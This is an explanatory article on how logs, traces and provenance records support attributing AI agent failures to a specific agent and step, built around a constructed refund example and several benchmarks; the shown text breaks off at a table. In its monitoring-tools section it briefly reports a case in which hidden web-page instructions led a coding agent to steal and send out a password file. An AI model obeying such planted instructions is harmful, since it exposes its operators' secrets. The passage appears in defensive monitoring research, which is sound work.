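# Logging, tracing and provenance for attributing AI agent failures

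## AI agents, their records and what failure attribution asks

Failure attribution means working out which part of an AI system caused a task to fail. With AI agents, this usually means identifying the agent and the step responsible. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools and reading the results, in a loop that ordinary software runs. Companies use agents to write code, do research and deal with customers, and several agents may share one job. People rarely watch agents work, so anyone investigating a failure depends on the logs, traces and, less often, provenance records that the run left behind.

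### How an agent runs

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text. It cannot look up an order or move money on its own. The software around it, called the harness, supplies everything else, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists as the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails. A tool is a function that the harness can run when the model's output calls for it, such as searching a database or sending a payment.

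The loop begins when the harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model produces either a reply for the user or a tool call, a piece of text naming a tool and its arguments. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far, and sends the longer text back to the model. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the same loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and treats it as common to all agents.

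The text that the model receives at a given step is its context. The model has only this text and what it learned in training to work from. It does not retain the conversation between calls, so the harness has to send it again. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that each new message is sent with the earlier messages and tool calls. The prompt keeps growing, but every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens (word fragments) in one call, counting both input and output. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so the harness may eventually have to shorten or drop older material. Anyone reading the records later therefore cannot assume that the model saw everything from steps 1 to 39 at step 40.

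Memory is a store outside the context that the agent can write to and read back, perhaps months later in a different run. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* counts it among the basic parts of an agent, along with tools and feedback from the environment. A memory entry that was correct when written can be wrong by the time another agent reads it.

An agent can also delegate work by sending another agent an instruction and getting a message back, much as it would call a tool. The agent that divides up the work is usually called the orchestrator. The receiving agent has its own context, which contains the instruction but not the reasons for it unless someone passes them on, and it may belong to a different company. A run is one execution of the whole system on one task, from request to outcome.

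### The refund run

The following run is a constructed example. A retailer operates an orchestrator and a lookup agent, and a separate payment firm operates its own agent.

1. The retailer's orchestrator reads a customer's request for a refund of 420 euros.
2. It asks the lookup agent for the customer's payment reference.
3. The lookup agent reads memory and picks a stale reference, which now belongs to another customer.
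4. It returns the reference to the orchestrator.
5. The orchestrator instructs the payment firm's agent to pay 420 euros to that reference.
6. The payment firm's agent resolves the reference to an account and calls a transfer tool.
7. The tool returns "success".
8. A checker finds that the wrong person received the money.

Suppose also that no step in the run can reverse a transfer and that the retailer never told the orchestrator to check the reference.

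No step in the refund run raises an error. The "success" at step 7 is accurate, since the tool did move 420 euros to the account it was given. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts such silent failures with those of traditional programs, which throw an exception at the point of failure. In this run, the mistake is discovered five steps after it occurs, at a different company.

### Logs, traces and provenance

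A log is a stored list of events with times and details. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes agent logs as semi-structured. Fields such as the type of operation or the name of the model have a fixed form, while the contents (users' questions, retrieved material, the model's messages) are mostly free text. Logs come from instrumentation, which is code wrapped around the agent's functions or placed at its boundaries, so a log holds only what somebody arranged to capture. The survey distinguishes logging of whole runs, of single calls to models and tools, and of messages between agents or components. A system can have one of these without the others. If the retailer logs only calls to tools, its log will include the memory read at step 3 but may omit the handover at step 5.

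A span records one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and links to the operation that started it. A trace is all the spans of one run, joined by a shared identifier that the software passes from operation to operation. In a trace of the refund run, the memory read's span would be nested inside the lookup agent's span, which would be nested inside the orchestrator's.

Provenance is a record of what each message, result or decision was derived from and who derived it. The reference in the payment instruction came from the lookup agent's reply. The reply came from a memory entry, which a person or program had copied on some date from an earlier order or form.

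An investigator uses the log to find out what happened, the trace to find out which operation it happened in, and provenance to find out where a value came from. A link between spans in a trace shows only that one operation started another, but traces are easy to confuse with provenance because they also look like chains of causes. Suppose the customer had typed a payment reference into the request at step 1. The trace would have the same shape, with a memory read at step 3 and a transfer at step 6, whether the orchestrator used that reference or the one from memory. An investigator could probably tell which one it used by comparing the two references, but only if the trace also stores the text of each message.

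*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a full record. For each step, the record contains the step number, the agent's identity, the complete input the agent received and its output. If the agent used a tool, the record also includes the tool's name, arguments, output and status. For the whole run, it contains the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's code. Many records contain far less than this and cannot support attribution at all, and Wang and colleagues warn that even a detailed log may not be sufficient evidence.

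### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure. It holds 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, each labelled by human experts with the responsible agent and step. The best automated methods matched the experts on the agent in 53.5% of cases and on the step in 14.2%. Newer models do better on the step but still get it wrong about half the time. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested them on the 126 failures from automatically generated systems, whose logs have at most ten steps. GPT-5.5 named the right step 45% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%.

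Zhang and colleagues define "the right step" exactly. In a failed run, suppose a mistake that agent i made at step t is replaced with a correct action, everything before it stays the same, and the later steps can adjust. If the run would then succeed, the pair (i, t) is a decisive error. If several pairs qualify, the earliest is the answer. In the refund run, correcting step 3 would get the money to the right customer. Correcting step 5 would too, if the orchestrator noticed that the reference was stale and asked again. Step 3 comes first, so the answer is the lookup agent at step 3. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for this step. A model proposes a corrected action for each step in turn, the software replays the run from there, and the search stops at the first correction that makes the run succeed.

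Finding the first visible mistake in the log is no substitute for this test, because failed runs contain many mistakes that are later repaired or have no effect. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counted 381 local errors in 50 failed runs, or about 7.6 per run. Excluding the one critical error in each run, the agents later repaired 61.9% of the errors, and another 6.6% remained but had no effect. Expert annotators can also mark the wrong error. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Who&When run in which the orchestrator recovered from the failure that experts had marked by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The run became unrecoverable only later, because of a hallucinated file path.

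The origin step is where the fault entered the run, and the decisive step is the earliest step after which the failure could no longer be avoided. The two often coincide. In the refund run, both are step 3, because the lookup agent picked the stale reference there and nothing later in the run was set up to catch it.

Suppose instead that the retailer had instructed the orchestrator to confirm, before any payment, that the reference belongs to the customer. The lookup agent makes the same mistake, so the origin step is still 3, but the run is now recoverable after that step because the orchestrator still has to check the reference. The orchestrator misses that chance at step 5, when it sends the payment instruction without checking. The decisive step therefore moves from 3 to 5, and the agent to name changes from the lookup agent to the orchestrator. This follows Chen and colleagues, who place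 the decisive step where an agent with an explicit duty to check misses its opportunity. Their example is a verifier that lets through a hallucinated fact from two steps earlier.

The earliest-correction test of Zhang and colleagues also selects step 3 in the variant, since correcting that step would still have saved the run. A third test, from Naagarajan and Streif (2026) in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, counts a step as decisive only if it makes the goal unreachable. They use replay to find the first database change after which the correct actions no longer lead to the correct end state. In the refund run, this test would select a different step, the transfer at step 6, because until then some agent could in principle have stopped the payment.

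| Test | Refund run | Variant in which the orchestrator must check |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest mistake whose correction saves the run (Zhang and colleagues) | Step 3 | Step 3 |
| Point at which failure becomes inevitable, given who had a duty to check (Chen and colleagues) | Step 3 | Step 5 |
| First action that puts the goal out of reach (Naagarajan and Streif) | Step 6 | Step 6 |

The great advantage of the replay test is that a machine can run it without anyone having to judge what each agent's duties were. But it tends to identify the last irreversible act, which here was carried out by a payment agent that followed its instructions. Often it finds no decisive step at all. Of the 596 failures that Naagarajan and Streif examined, only 66 (11.1%) had a decisive step that replay could verify. In most of the others, the agent had given up while the goal was still within reach. In the refund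 example, this would happen if the lookup agent found no reference and the orchestrator closed the case. The customer would not have been paid, but no single step would have made the refund impossible.

Researchers also disagree about whether each failure has a single correct attribution. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts marked the failure-inducing steps in 289 logs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. One analyst might expect an agent to search the web first while another accepts starting with code, so the two would place the failure at different steps. The paper concludes that several attributions can be valid at once. By contrast, Qi and colleagues' annotators agreed almost perfectly about customer-service runs (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, where 1 is complete agreement) and reasonably well about much longer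 coding runs (0.67). Part of the gap probably comes from the instructions. Qi and colleagues asked for the earliest mistake responsible for the failure, whereas In and colleagues let their experts mark as many steps as they liked and deliberately gave them no guidance on what a correct run should look like. If so, a fair amount of the disagreement should go away once people settle which question they are asking and what each agent was supposed to do. Some would remain where there are two reasonable ways to do the task.

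### Cause, blame and liability

Attributing the failure to the lookup agent at step 3 means claiming that the right customer would have received the money if that step had gone differently. That does not imply that the agent was badly built or that its makers are at fault. The agent may have read memory and returned the matching entry, just as its designers intended. The entry was stale because the reference had passed to another customer and nobody had updated the retailer's memory. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an agent is sometimes "the wrong causal unit". The fault may lie in a data store, or in the connection between two components that each work as designed.

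Blame is a judgement about who should have acted differently. The candidates include the engineers who gave memory entries no expiry date and the manager who let payments go out without a check, none of whom appear in the eight steps. For this reason, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* stores automated attributions separately from signed ones and requires a decision by a named person before an attribution assigns responsibility to an organization. Agreement among several automated readers does not replace that decision.

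Legal liability is a separate question about who must compensate whom. It depends on contracts, statutes and standards of care, most of which no trace records. The retailer may well owe its customer 420 euros whether the failure is attributed to the lookup agent or the orchestrator.

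## When a record is enough to identify the cause of a failure

A record is sufficient to answer a question when the answer is the same for every run that could have produced that record. If two possible runs went wrong at different steps but left identical records, the record is not sufficient to identify the step where the failure began, because no method that reads only the record can be right about both runs.

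### Two runs with the same record

Deleting one detail from the refund run's log is enough to create this problem. Suppose the retailer's log stores the text of the payment instruction at step 5. For steps 3 and 4, it shows only that the lookup agent read memory and replied, and leaves out the reference that the agent chose. It stores no prompts. Two different runs now fit the log:

- In run A, the lookup agent picks the stale reference and the orchestrator copies it into the payment instruction. This is the original refund run, and its origin is step 3.
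- In run B, the lookup agent picks the right reference and returns it. But the orchestrator's context also contains an old order from the same customer, and the orchestrator uses the stale reference it finds there. The origin is step 5.

In both runs, the log shows a memory read, a reply, an instruction to pay the stale reference, a transfer with the status "success" and a complaint from the checker. If the timings also match, nothing in the log distinguishes the two runs. An analyst who answers "step 3" is right about run A and wrong about run B, and a better model or a panel of experts would do no better. If the log had recorded the reference that the lookup agent returned, anyone could tell the runs apart.

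Randomizing the answer doesn't help. Suppose a method given this log outputs step 3 with probability p. It is correct on run A with probability p and on run B with probability at most 1 − p. These add up to at most 1, so if the runs are equally common, the method's expected accuracy cannot exceed 50%. With k equally common origins behind one record, the limit is 1/k. A method can avoid wrong answers altogether only by reporting that the record is not enough to identify the origin.

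Engineers used this argument long before AI agents existed. *Distributed Analysis for Diagnosability in Concurrent Systems* (2015) restates a 1995 definition, under which an observer cannot diagnose a fault if the system has two endless paths that look the same from outside and only one contains the fault. *Source Detection in Complex Networks* (2026), which covers tracing where a spread began, adds that the estimation method does not affect whether observations can identify the source. Janssen's *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and the law, defining a record as failing to answer a question when its content does not determine the true answer.

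*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that when an agent handles several delegated jobs at once and no field in the log ties an action to a job, the same log fits more than one way of dividing the actions between the jobs. The paper's six-event example doesn't show this, because its two supposedly different divisions give the same three events to the first job. The general proof doesn't depend on the example.

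### Different questions need different evidence

Even in the log with the missing reference, the checker's result shows that the run failed. The payment instruction and the transfer show the type of failure (a payment to the wrong person) and which agent moved the money. Only the failure's origin can't be determined. Control theorists have separate terms for being able to detect a fault and being able to identify its type. In *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023), a system is diagnosable if observations reveal within a bounded number of events that a fault has occurred, and isolatable if they also reveal its type.

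Identifying the decisive step can require more evidence than identifying the origin step. In the variant of the refund run where the orchestrator had to check the reference, an investigator would need the orchestrator's instructions to know about that duty. Under the earliest-correction test of Zhang and colleagues, the investigator must also know whether the run would have succeeded after a correction, which is not an event in the run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it. Some failures also have more than one origin. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) treats attribution as finding a set of steps, because several errors often combine to make a complex task fail.

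Sometimes the missing evidence is a connection between events. Janssen describes two agents in one organization, one of which may read confidential material about a deal while the other may send messages to a trading desk. A log can show that both agents stayed within their permissions without showing whether confidential information reached the desk. The record can settle that question only if it links what the first agent read to what the second one sent and identifies which material was confidential. Janssen presents these only as necessary conditions, since a record that meets them could still be incomplete or false.

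Whether a record is enough to identify the cause can also change during a run. Up to step 7, the refund log is consistent with a correct refund unless the reader knows whose reference the orchestrator used. The checker's finding at step 8 removes the doubt. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes a system in which an error always becomes visible eventually but may stay hidden for any number of steps first.

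The size of a log is a poor guide to whether it is enough to identify the cause of a failure. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026) tested services written by coding agents, with 1,615 intended faults per model. The services logged plenty, including request events and status codes, but exposed at most 13.99% of the injected faults. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that whether a record is sufficient depends on the task, not on the number of fields, and that later processing cannot faithfully recover evidence that was never logged.

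### Removing evidence in TelemetrySuffBench

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) measures how much worse attribution gets when particular evidence is missing. Zhu and Pu generated 312 traces of agent pipelines that update a ticket, a document or an order and then verify the result. Of these, 96 are clean and 216 contain a fault.

The faults resemble the one in the refund run. Each task has a correct record to update and an alternative, both listed in a registry of valid references. The generator inserts a valid reference to the wrong record at one of nine components, such as memory, planning or retrieval. This has no effect until some steps later, when a resolver turns the reference into a concrete record. The update then succeeds on the wrong record, and a verifier finds the mismatch. The generator stores the fault's true origin separately, where the models have no access to it.

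The 216 faulty traces form 108 pairs. Both traces in a pair have the same task, workflow, symptom and outcome, but the fault enters at a different component in each, as in runs A and B.

Zhu and Pu gave five models six views of each trace and asked them to detect the fault and name its origin. One view contained only fields with a direct generic match in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording traces, metrics and logs. Another was limited in the same way to OpenInference, a related set of conventions for AI applications. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best. F1 combines missed faults and false alarms into one score, with a maximum of 100%.

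| View | Detection (F1) | Correct origin step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Contents replaced by a placeholder | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Metadata: event types, statuses, links, tool names and arguments | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Structure: event order, types, statuses and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |
| Generic OpenTelemetry fields | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Generic OpenInference fields | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |

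With the full trace, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 identified the right step 97.2% of the time, GPT-5.5 90.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 84.7% and Qwen 3.7 Max 33.8%. Even with the full trace, the models' scores for classifying the fault into one of two types ranged from 39.8% to 79.9%.

With the restricted metadata, OpenTelemetry and OpenInference views, about 98% to 99% of answers made the same mistake of naming the update to the wrong record as the cause. In the refund run, that would mean blaming the payment firm's agent for the transfer. A company that judged its logs by whether they reveal failures would be satisfied with these views, but would then blame the wrong component nearly every time.

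Zhu and Pu sorted the fields into seven groups and removed each group in turn to find out which evidence matters. They used 216 of the traces, 144 of them faulty, so the scores with all fields present differ slightly from those above. They also tried three small combinations of groups.

| Fields the models could see | Correct origin step |
|---|---|
| All seven groups | 40.3–100% |
| All except decisions (the reference selected) | 0% |
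| All except provenance (the registry and retrieved documents) | 9.0–66.0% |
| All except links between steps | 56.2–100% |
| All except tool inputs, results and state | 81.2–100% |
| All except the verifier's expected and actual values | 39.6–99.3% |
| All except final status | 41.0–100% |
| Only identity, decisions, provenance and verifier values | 86.1–100% |
| Only decisions, provenance and verifier values | 5.6–61.8% |
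| Only tool and state fields, verifier values and final status | 0% |

Every model scored zero when the content of decisions was removed from the traces. Zhu and Pu prove that the two traces in each pair become identical without it, so by the argument about runs A and B, no method could have scored above 50%. The models scored zero because 98.1% of their answers named the step where the resolver used the reference, which is never the origin. The missing evidence therefore explains only part of the drop, and the rest comes from the models' tendency to name the first step where something visibly happens.

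Removing provenance lowered accuracy by 19.4 to 79.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Without the registry, a reader can see which reference a component selected but has to work out what that reference pointed to. GPT-5.6 Sol still did this in 66.0% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 9.0%, so at least some of the traces still contained enough information to find the origin. Adding identity (which agent or component did what) to records that already contained decisions, provenance and verifier values raised accuracy by 38.2 to 93.8 points.

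These patterns held in two further tests. On 216 fresh traces from the same generator, accuracy with the full trace changed by at most 4.9 points, and accuracy without the decision fields stayed at zero. Zhu and Pu also built 25 traces with a different fault, in which a component accepts evidence it should have reconciled first. GPT-5.6 Sol found the origin in 92.0% of these with the full trace and in none without the decision fields, while its detection accuracy stayed at 96.7%.

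Naturally occurring failures were much harder. Zhu and Pu gave the five models 218 traces from the benchmark of Chen and colleagues. With full content, the models named the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases and the responsible component in 16.1% to 41.7%. With the content redacted, every model scored zero on both. Blind guesses should sometimes name the right component, so the zeros probably mean the models often declined to answer or gave invalid answers, which the benchmark counts as wrong. Because Zhu and Pu redacted all the content at once, this check supports the claim that content matters but not the ranking of decisions and provenance above other fields. It also doesn't test detection, because every trace in the set is a failure.

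### Whether models decline to answer

When a record fits two origins, the right response is to decline to name one. Zhu and Pu tested whether models do this on 72 pairs of traces, hiding fields until the model's full input was byte-for-byte identical for both traces in a pair. They instructed the models to report insufficient evidence in such cases. For each pair, they prepared a sparse version with few fields and a rich version that kept as many fields as possible while still fitting both origins.

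None of the five models named an origin on the sparse version. On the rich version, three usually did, and two of those did every time. The table shows how often each model wrongly named an origin on the rich version, under the plain instruction and under a stricter one that required it to rule out other origins first. The last column shows how often the model declined to name an origin when the record did identify it.

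| Model | Wrongly named an origin, plain instruction | Wrongly named an origin, stricter instruction | Declined without need, plain → stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% → 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% → 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |

Several models seem to respond to how much the record contains rather than whether it distinguishes between the possible origins of the failure. This is worrying because a detailed log with one crucial gap is probably more common in practice than a nearly empty one. The stricter instruction helped three models, but it also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to answer in a third of the cases it could have answered. On fresh traces, it also helped a fourth model, and only Qwen 3.7 Max remained unchanged.

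Investigators can more easily decline to confirm a cause when they have a separate verdict for missing evidence. The attribution procedure in *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with geographic information, gives each proposed cause one of three verdicts: supported, insufficient or rejected. "Insufficient" means that the cause is plausible but necessary evidence is missing. The reviewer must still pick one primary cause, but picking a cause does not upgrade its verdict.

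### The argument that attribution needs good records

The case for treating good records as a precondition of attribution has three premises:

1. Someone attributing a past failure has only the run's record to go on.
2. If runs with different origins leave the same record, nobody can tell from that record which of them happened.
3. The records that organizations keep often omit the details that would separate those origins.

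If all three claims are true, many attributions will remain guesses until the records improve, however capable the model that reads them. The claim about identical records is true by logic, so the argument depends on the other two. There is fairly little evidence on how often organizations keep inadequate records. The survey *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes the metrics, logs and traces of existing agent systems as often unreliable, incomplete or insufficient in meaning. TelemetrySuffBench shows what happens when fields are missing but not how often companies leave them out.

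By this argument, records are necessary, but in practice they are not always sufficient. Even with full traces, Qwen 3.7 Max found only a third of the failures' origins. In Chen and colleagues' study, human experts with full records of real failures reached only moderate agreement about which step was responsible (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 1 is complete agreement). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a complete record can still support several explanations.

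#### Background knowledge

Investigators usually have information beyond the record. They may know that the lookup agent was at fault in nine of the last ten comparable failures. If runs A and B leave identical logs, reading the log doesn't change the odds between them, so the investigator should still put 90% on the lookup agent. That is a good reason to repair the lookup agent first, but a much weaker reason to tell the customer that it made this particular mistake, because an investigator who always followed these odds would never blame the orchestrator, even in the runs where it was at fault.

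General knowledge can also make an attribution method look better than it is. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data, because the labels usually fell there. On failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, the rule was right about as often as chance. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) found something similar among seven models that diagnose faults in data pipelines. The models were right 48% of the time on average, but in about 18% of their correct diagnoses they had inspected less than half of the evidence path that the benchmark accepts. In some of those cases, they may have followed another valid path that the scoring does not recognize.

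Knowing how the system works is more useful than knowing the odds. If the retailer's engineers can show that the orchestrator never has access to old orders or any other source of the stale reference, run B could not have happened, and the log with the missing reference is sufficient. This is an exception to the first premise, and it means that whether a record is sufficient depends on which runs the system could have produced. But to show this, the engineers need a separate record of which version of the code and prompts was running that day.

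#### Re-running the system

Re-running an agent can produce evidence that the log doesn't contain. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to restore the agent's state partway through a run, change one part of the history it sees, and let it continue. If removing a suspect message makes the failure disappear, that is much better evidence of the cause than a reader's opinion of the transcript.

But restoring the right state depends on what somebody saved. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment where tools failed at random. They restored each snapshot into a process with the same random seed as the original and compared what followed with the live run. The two differed for 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and for 20 states when it was 20%. The snapshots had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers. Once they saved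 and restored that position, every difference disappeared.

The restored copies matched one another in all 24 states, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. A snapshot can therefore look complete and still omit something that affects the run. The experiment doesn't show that the missing position would have led anyone to a wrong attribution, because it used a fixed script in place of a language model and the final outcomes never differed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that exact replay may be unavailable for provider-hosted models.

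Re-running also has practical limits, which Wang and colleagues list as irreversible actions, outside dependencies and cost. In the refund run, the retailer wouldn't want to send another 420 euros to the wrong person, and the payment firm might refuse to take part. Suppose the retailer re-runs only the lookup agent, and it picks the stale reference in eight of ten attempts. This shows that the agent tends to pick the stale reference, which makes run A more likely but doesn't establish what the agent did in the original run. If somebody has corrected the memory entry in the meantime, the retailer can't learn even this tendency from a re-run.

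#### When more data misleads

Models in TelemetrySuffBench sometimes did worse with more evidence. Four of the five did at least as well without tool inputs, results and state as they did with all the fields. Qwen 3.7 Max scored 40.3% with all the fields, and no model scored below 81.2% when these were removed, so it must have gained at least 40 points. The full traces contained the origin of the failure, so Qwen's low score on them was mostly a problem of reading. Zhang and colleagues had already found that seeing more of the log helps models name the responsible agent, but that long contexts make it harder for them to find the responsible step.

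None of this makes the smaller record more sufficient, because a careful reader can ignore an extra field, and adding one never makes two different records identical. It is a good reason to show the model only part of the record, but not to store less. Wang and colleagues warn that if a filter removes the decisive part of a run too early, later analysis cannot recover it. The main faults in TelemetrySuffBench also always start with a wrongly selected reference. If a tool had returned a false balance instead, the tool results would presumably have been the most important part to keep.

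#### Synthetic faults

The choice of faults also limits how much the exact numbers mean. Zhu and Pu placed the error in the decision fields, so removing those fields removed the error itself and predictably made it impossible to find. The more informative result is that detection stayed almost perfect, because it means a team could lose all ability to find the origins of failures without noticing any drop in its ability to catch them.

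Injected errors can also be too easy to find. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier to score each step of a run separately. It identified the faulty step from the agent's written reasoning 95% to 100% of the time in two sets of runs with injected errors. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, identified it 58.8% of the time in one of those sets. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, though differences between the tasks may explain part of that gap.

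TelemetrySuffBench may lack the same giveaways, since its faults are valid references, not text from a model told to make a mistake. But the fall from as high as 97.2% on generated traces to at most 24.3% on natural failures suggests that its best scores are weak evidence of performance in the field. This objection does not affect the argument about identical records, because artificial clues that make origins easier to find cannot help when both records in a pair are the same.

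#### What the standards allow

Zhu and Pu's result for the OpenTelemetry view applies to the conservative set of generic fields they chose, not to the standard as a whole. They used the same set for the OpenInference view. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also defines opt-in fields for model input and output messages, including tool arguments and results, and for retrieved documents. According to Arize's documentation, what OpenInference covers includes input and output values, messages, tool parameters and retrieved documents.

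An operator who turned on those fields could record the reference that the lookup agent returned at step 4, which would capture the difference between runs A and B. The near-zero scores therefore apply to traces that lack this content, regardless of which standard they follow.

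## How observability tools capture an agent's run

Where the recording code sits partly determines whether it captures the stale reference from the refund run. Engineers can put it inside the harness, in a proxy that relays the harness's traffic, or in the operating system underneath, and the memory read at step 3 leaves a different record in each place. Suppose the retailer keeps the lookup agent's memory in a small database file on its own server. The lookup tool is a function in the harness that starts a short script, which queries the file and returns the matching reference.

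### Code inside the harness

The simplest approach is to wrap the lookup function in a second function that records the time and the arguments, calls the original and records the result. A decorator is a short label in the source code that adds such a wrapper automatically. Langfuse, an open-source tracing tool, provides a decorator with separate settings for capturing inputs and outputs. Within an agent framework, a callback can do the same job. It is a function that the developer registers and the framework runs whenever a model or tool call starts or ends.

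At step 3, a wrapper with content capture on would record the customer's name, the stale reference and the time the lookup took. Linking the call to the right run is usually easy because the run's identifier is available in the same process. Recording also takes very little time. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026), an OpenTelemetry tracer increased an agent's response time by 0.1%.

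But a wrapper records only the function it wraps. This one would not show which file the script opened or which program last changed the entry. It records what the tool returned, which may differ from what the model received if the harness shortened the result before adding it to the context.

The identifier can also get lost when work moves to another thread or process. Langfuse's *Advanced features* tells Python developers to install an extra component to carry the trace context into worker threads, and gives separate instructions for multiple processes. If the retailer skipped this setup, the lookup agent's spans might form a separate trace, and an investigator would have to match them to the orchestrator's spans by time and content.

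### A proxy or gateway

A gateway between the harness and the model relays every prompt and reply and can keep a copy of each. It can record the model's reply containing the tool call and the next prompt, which includes the tool's result, but not the memory read itself, which happens on the retailer's server. Its log therefore contains the stale reference as the harness sent it to the model, after any shortening. If the orchestrator's traffic takes the same route, the log is enough to tell run A (the lookup agent returned the stale reference) from run B (the orchestrator took it from an old order).

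A gateway can also sit between the harness and its tools. It would then capture the instruction to the payment firm's agent at step 5 and the agent's answer, but not the lookup script, which runs locally.

The main difficulty is working out which requests belong together. The retailer may be handling dozens of refunds at once, and their requests reach the gateway interleaved. The harness can label each request with a run identifier, but then the gateway's log depends on the harness again. Without labels, an investigator can often chain one agent's requests, because each prompt normally begins with the text of the previous one. This stops working when the harness shortens the context. It also doesn't connect the lookup agent to the orchestrator, because the two agents' contexts may share only an instruction and a reply. If two customers' refunds produce the same instruction, more than one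 pairing of lookup agents with orchestrators may fit the log. Mishra and Sharad proved this ambiguity for delegated jobs.

### Probes in the operating system

A program has to go through the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. Probes in the kernel can record these requests without any change to the harness. On Linux, engineers can write these probes in eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. At step 3, the probes would record that the harness started a script and that the script opened the database file, but not that these events were related to a refund.

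#### AgentSight

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines kernel probes with the text of model calls to supply the missing meaning. That text is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight attaches probes to the functions that encryption libraries such as OpenSSL use to send and receive data, where the text is still readable. Other probes record new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel discards events from any process that doesn't descend from the agent.

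This produces one stream of prompts and replies and another of system events. AgentSight links them using three signals:

- **Process lineage.** A tree of which process started which connects the script to the harness.
- **Timing.** An event that closely follows a model reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, probably results from it.
- **Matching arguments.** A file name, web address or command in the reply may reappear in a system event.

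For step 3, lineage would connect the script to the lookup agent's harness, and timing would connect it to the reply that asked for the lookup. Matching would help if the harness put the customer's name on the script's command line. If the harness passed the name another way and handled two refunds within half a second, lineage and timing would fit both refunds equally well.

Zheng and colleagues' claim that the signals together "definitively establish causal relationships" seems too strong, since they did not measure how often the links are correct. Their evidence is three case studies. In one, hidden instructions in a web page led a coding agent to read a server's password file and send it to an outside machine. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, from which a second language model flagged the attack. In another, AgentSight recorded six coding agents working on one project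 and showed that they sometimes blocked each other by locking the same files.

AgentSight added little overhead. Zheng and colleagues ran the coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, repeating each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it. Running time rose by 3.4% for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. These figures are rough because the code-writing difference was only 1.1 seconds and a model's response time varies between runs.

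#### Following data through files

AgentSight's links start from a model reply, so they don't show how the stale reference got into the database file. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses kernel probes to answer this kind of question. The system marks the agent's process, then every file that a marked process writes to and every process that reads a marked file.

Cui and colleagues compared Agent-Warden with Langfuse on a task they designed to produce a particular chain of events. An agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and a separate monitoring script, which the agent had not started, later read the file. The Langfuse trace did not connect the monitoring script to the agent. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two versions of the system and two types of processor. They note that Langfuse can link programs that explicitly pass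 a trace identifier to each other, so the comparison applies to cases where nobody has instrumented one of the programs, which is probably common with old scripts. Agent-Warden slowed a synthetic workload of process and file operations by 0.2% to 3.5%.

Agent-Warden would be less helpful in the refund run. Its marks apply to whole files, so they could show that some agent had written to the memory database but not which entry it changed. The marks are also lost when the server restarts, so they may be gone if the stale entry is months old. Agent-Warden records no prompts, and it misses memory-mapped access, a way of reading files that some databases use. It can also report false links, because it marks a parent process whenever a marked child ends, even if the parent didn't use the child's output.

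Probes have one clear advantage over wrappers, since a faulty or manipulated harness cannot simply omit events from the probes' record. This holds only while the kernel is trustworthy, and only on machines where the retailer can install probes, which excludes those at the payment firm.

### What logging research covers

In their November 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues examined how well research systems cover these different kinds of evidence. From their 90 core studies, published between 2024 and August 2026, they compared 16 on logging against ten yes-or-no criteria:

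| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
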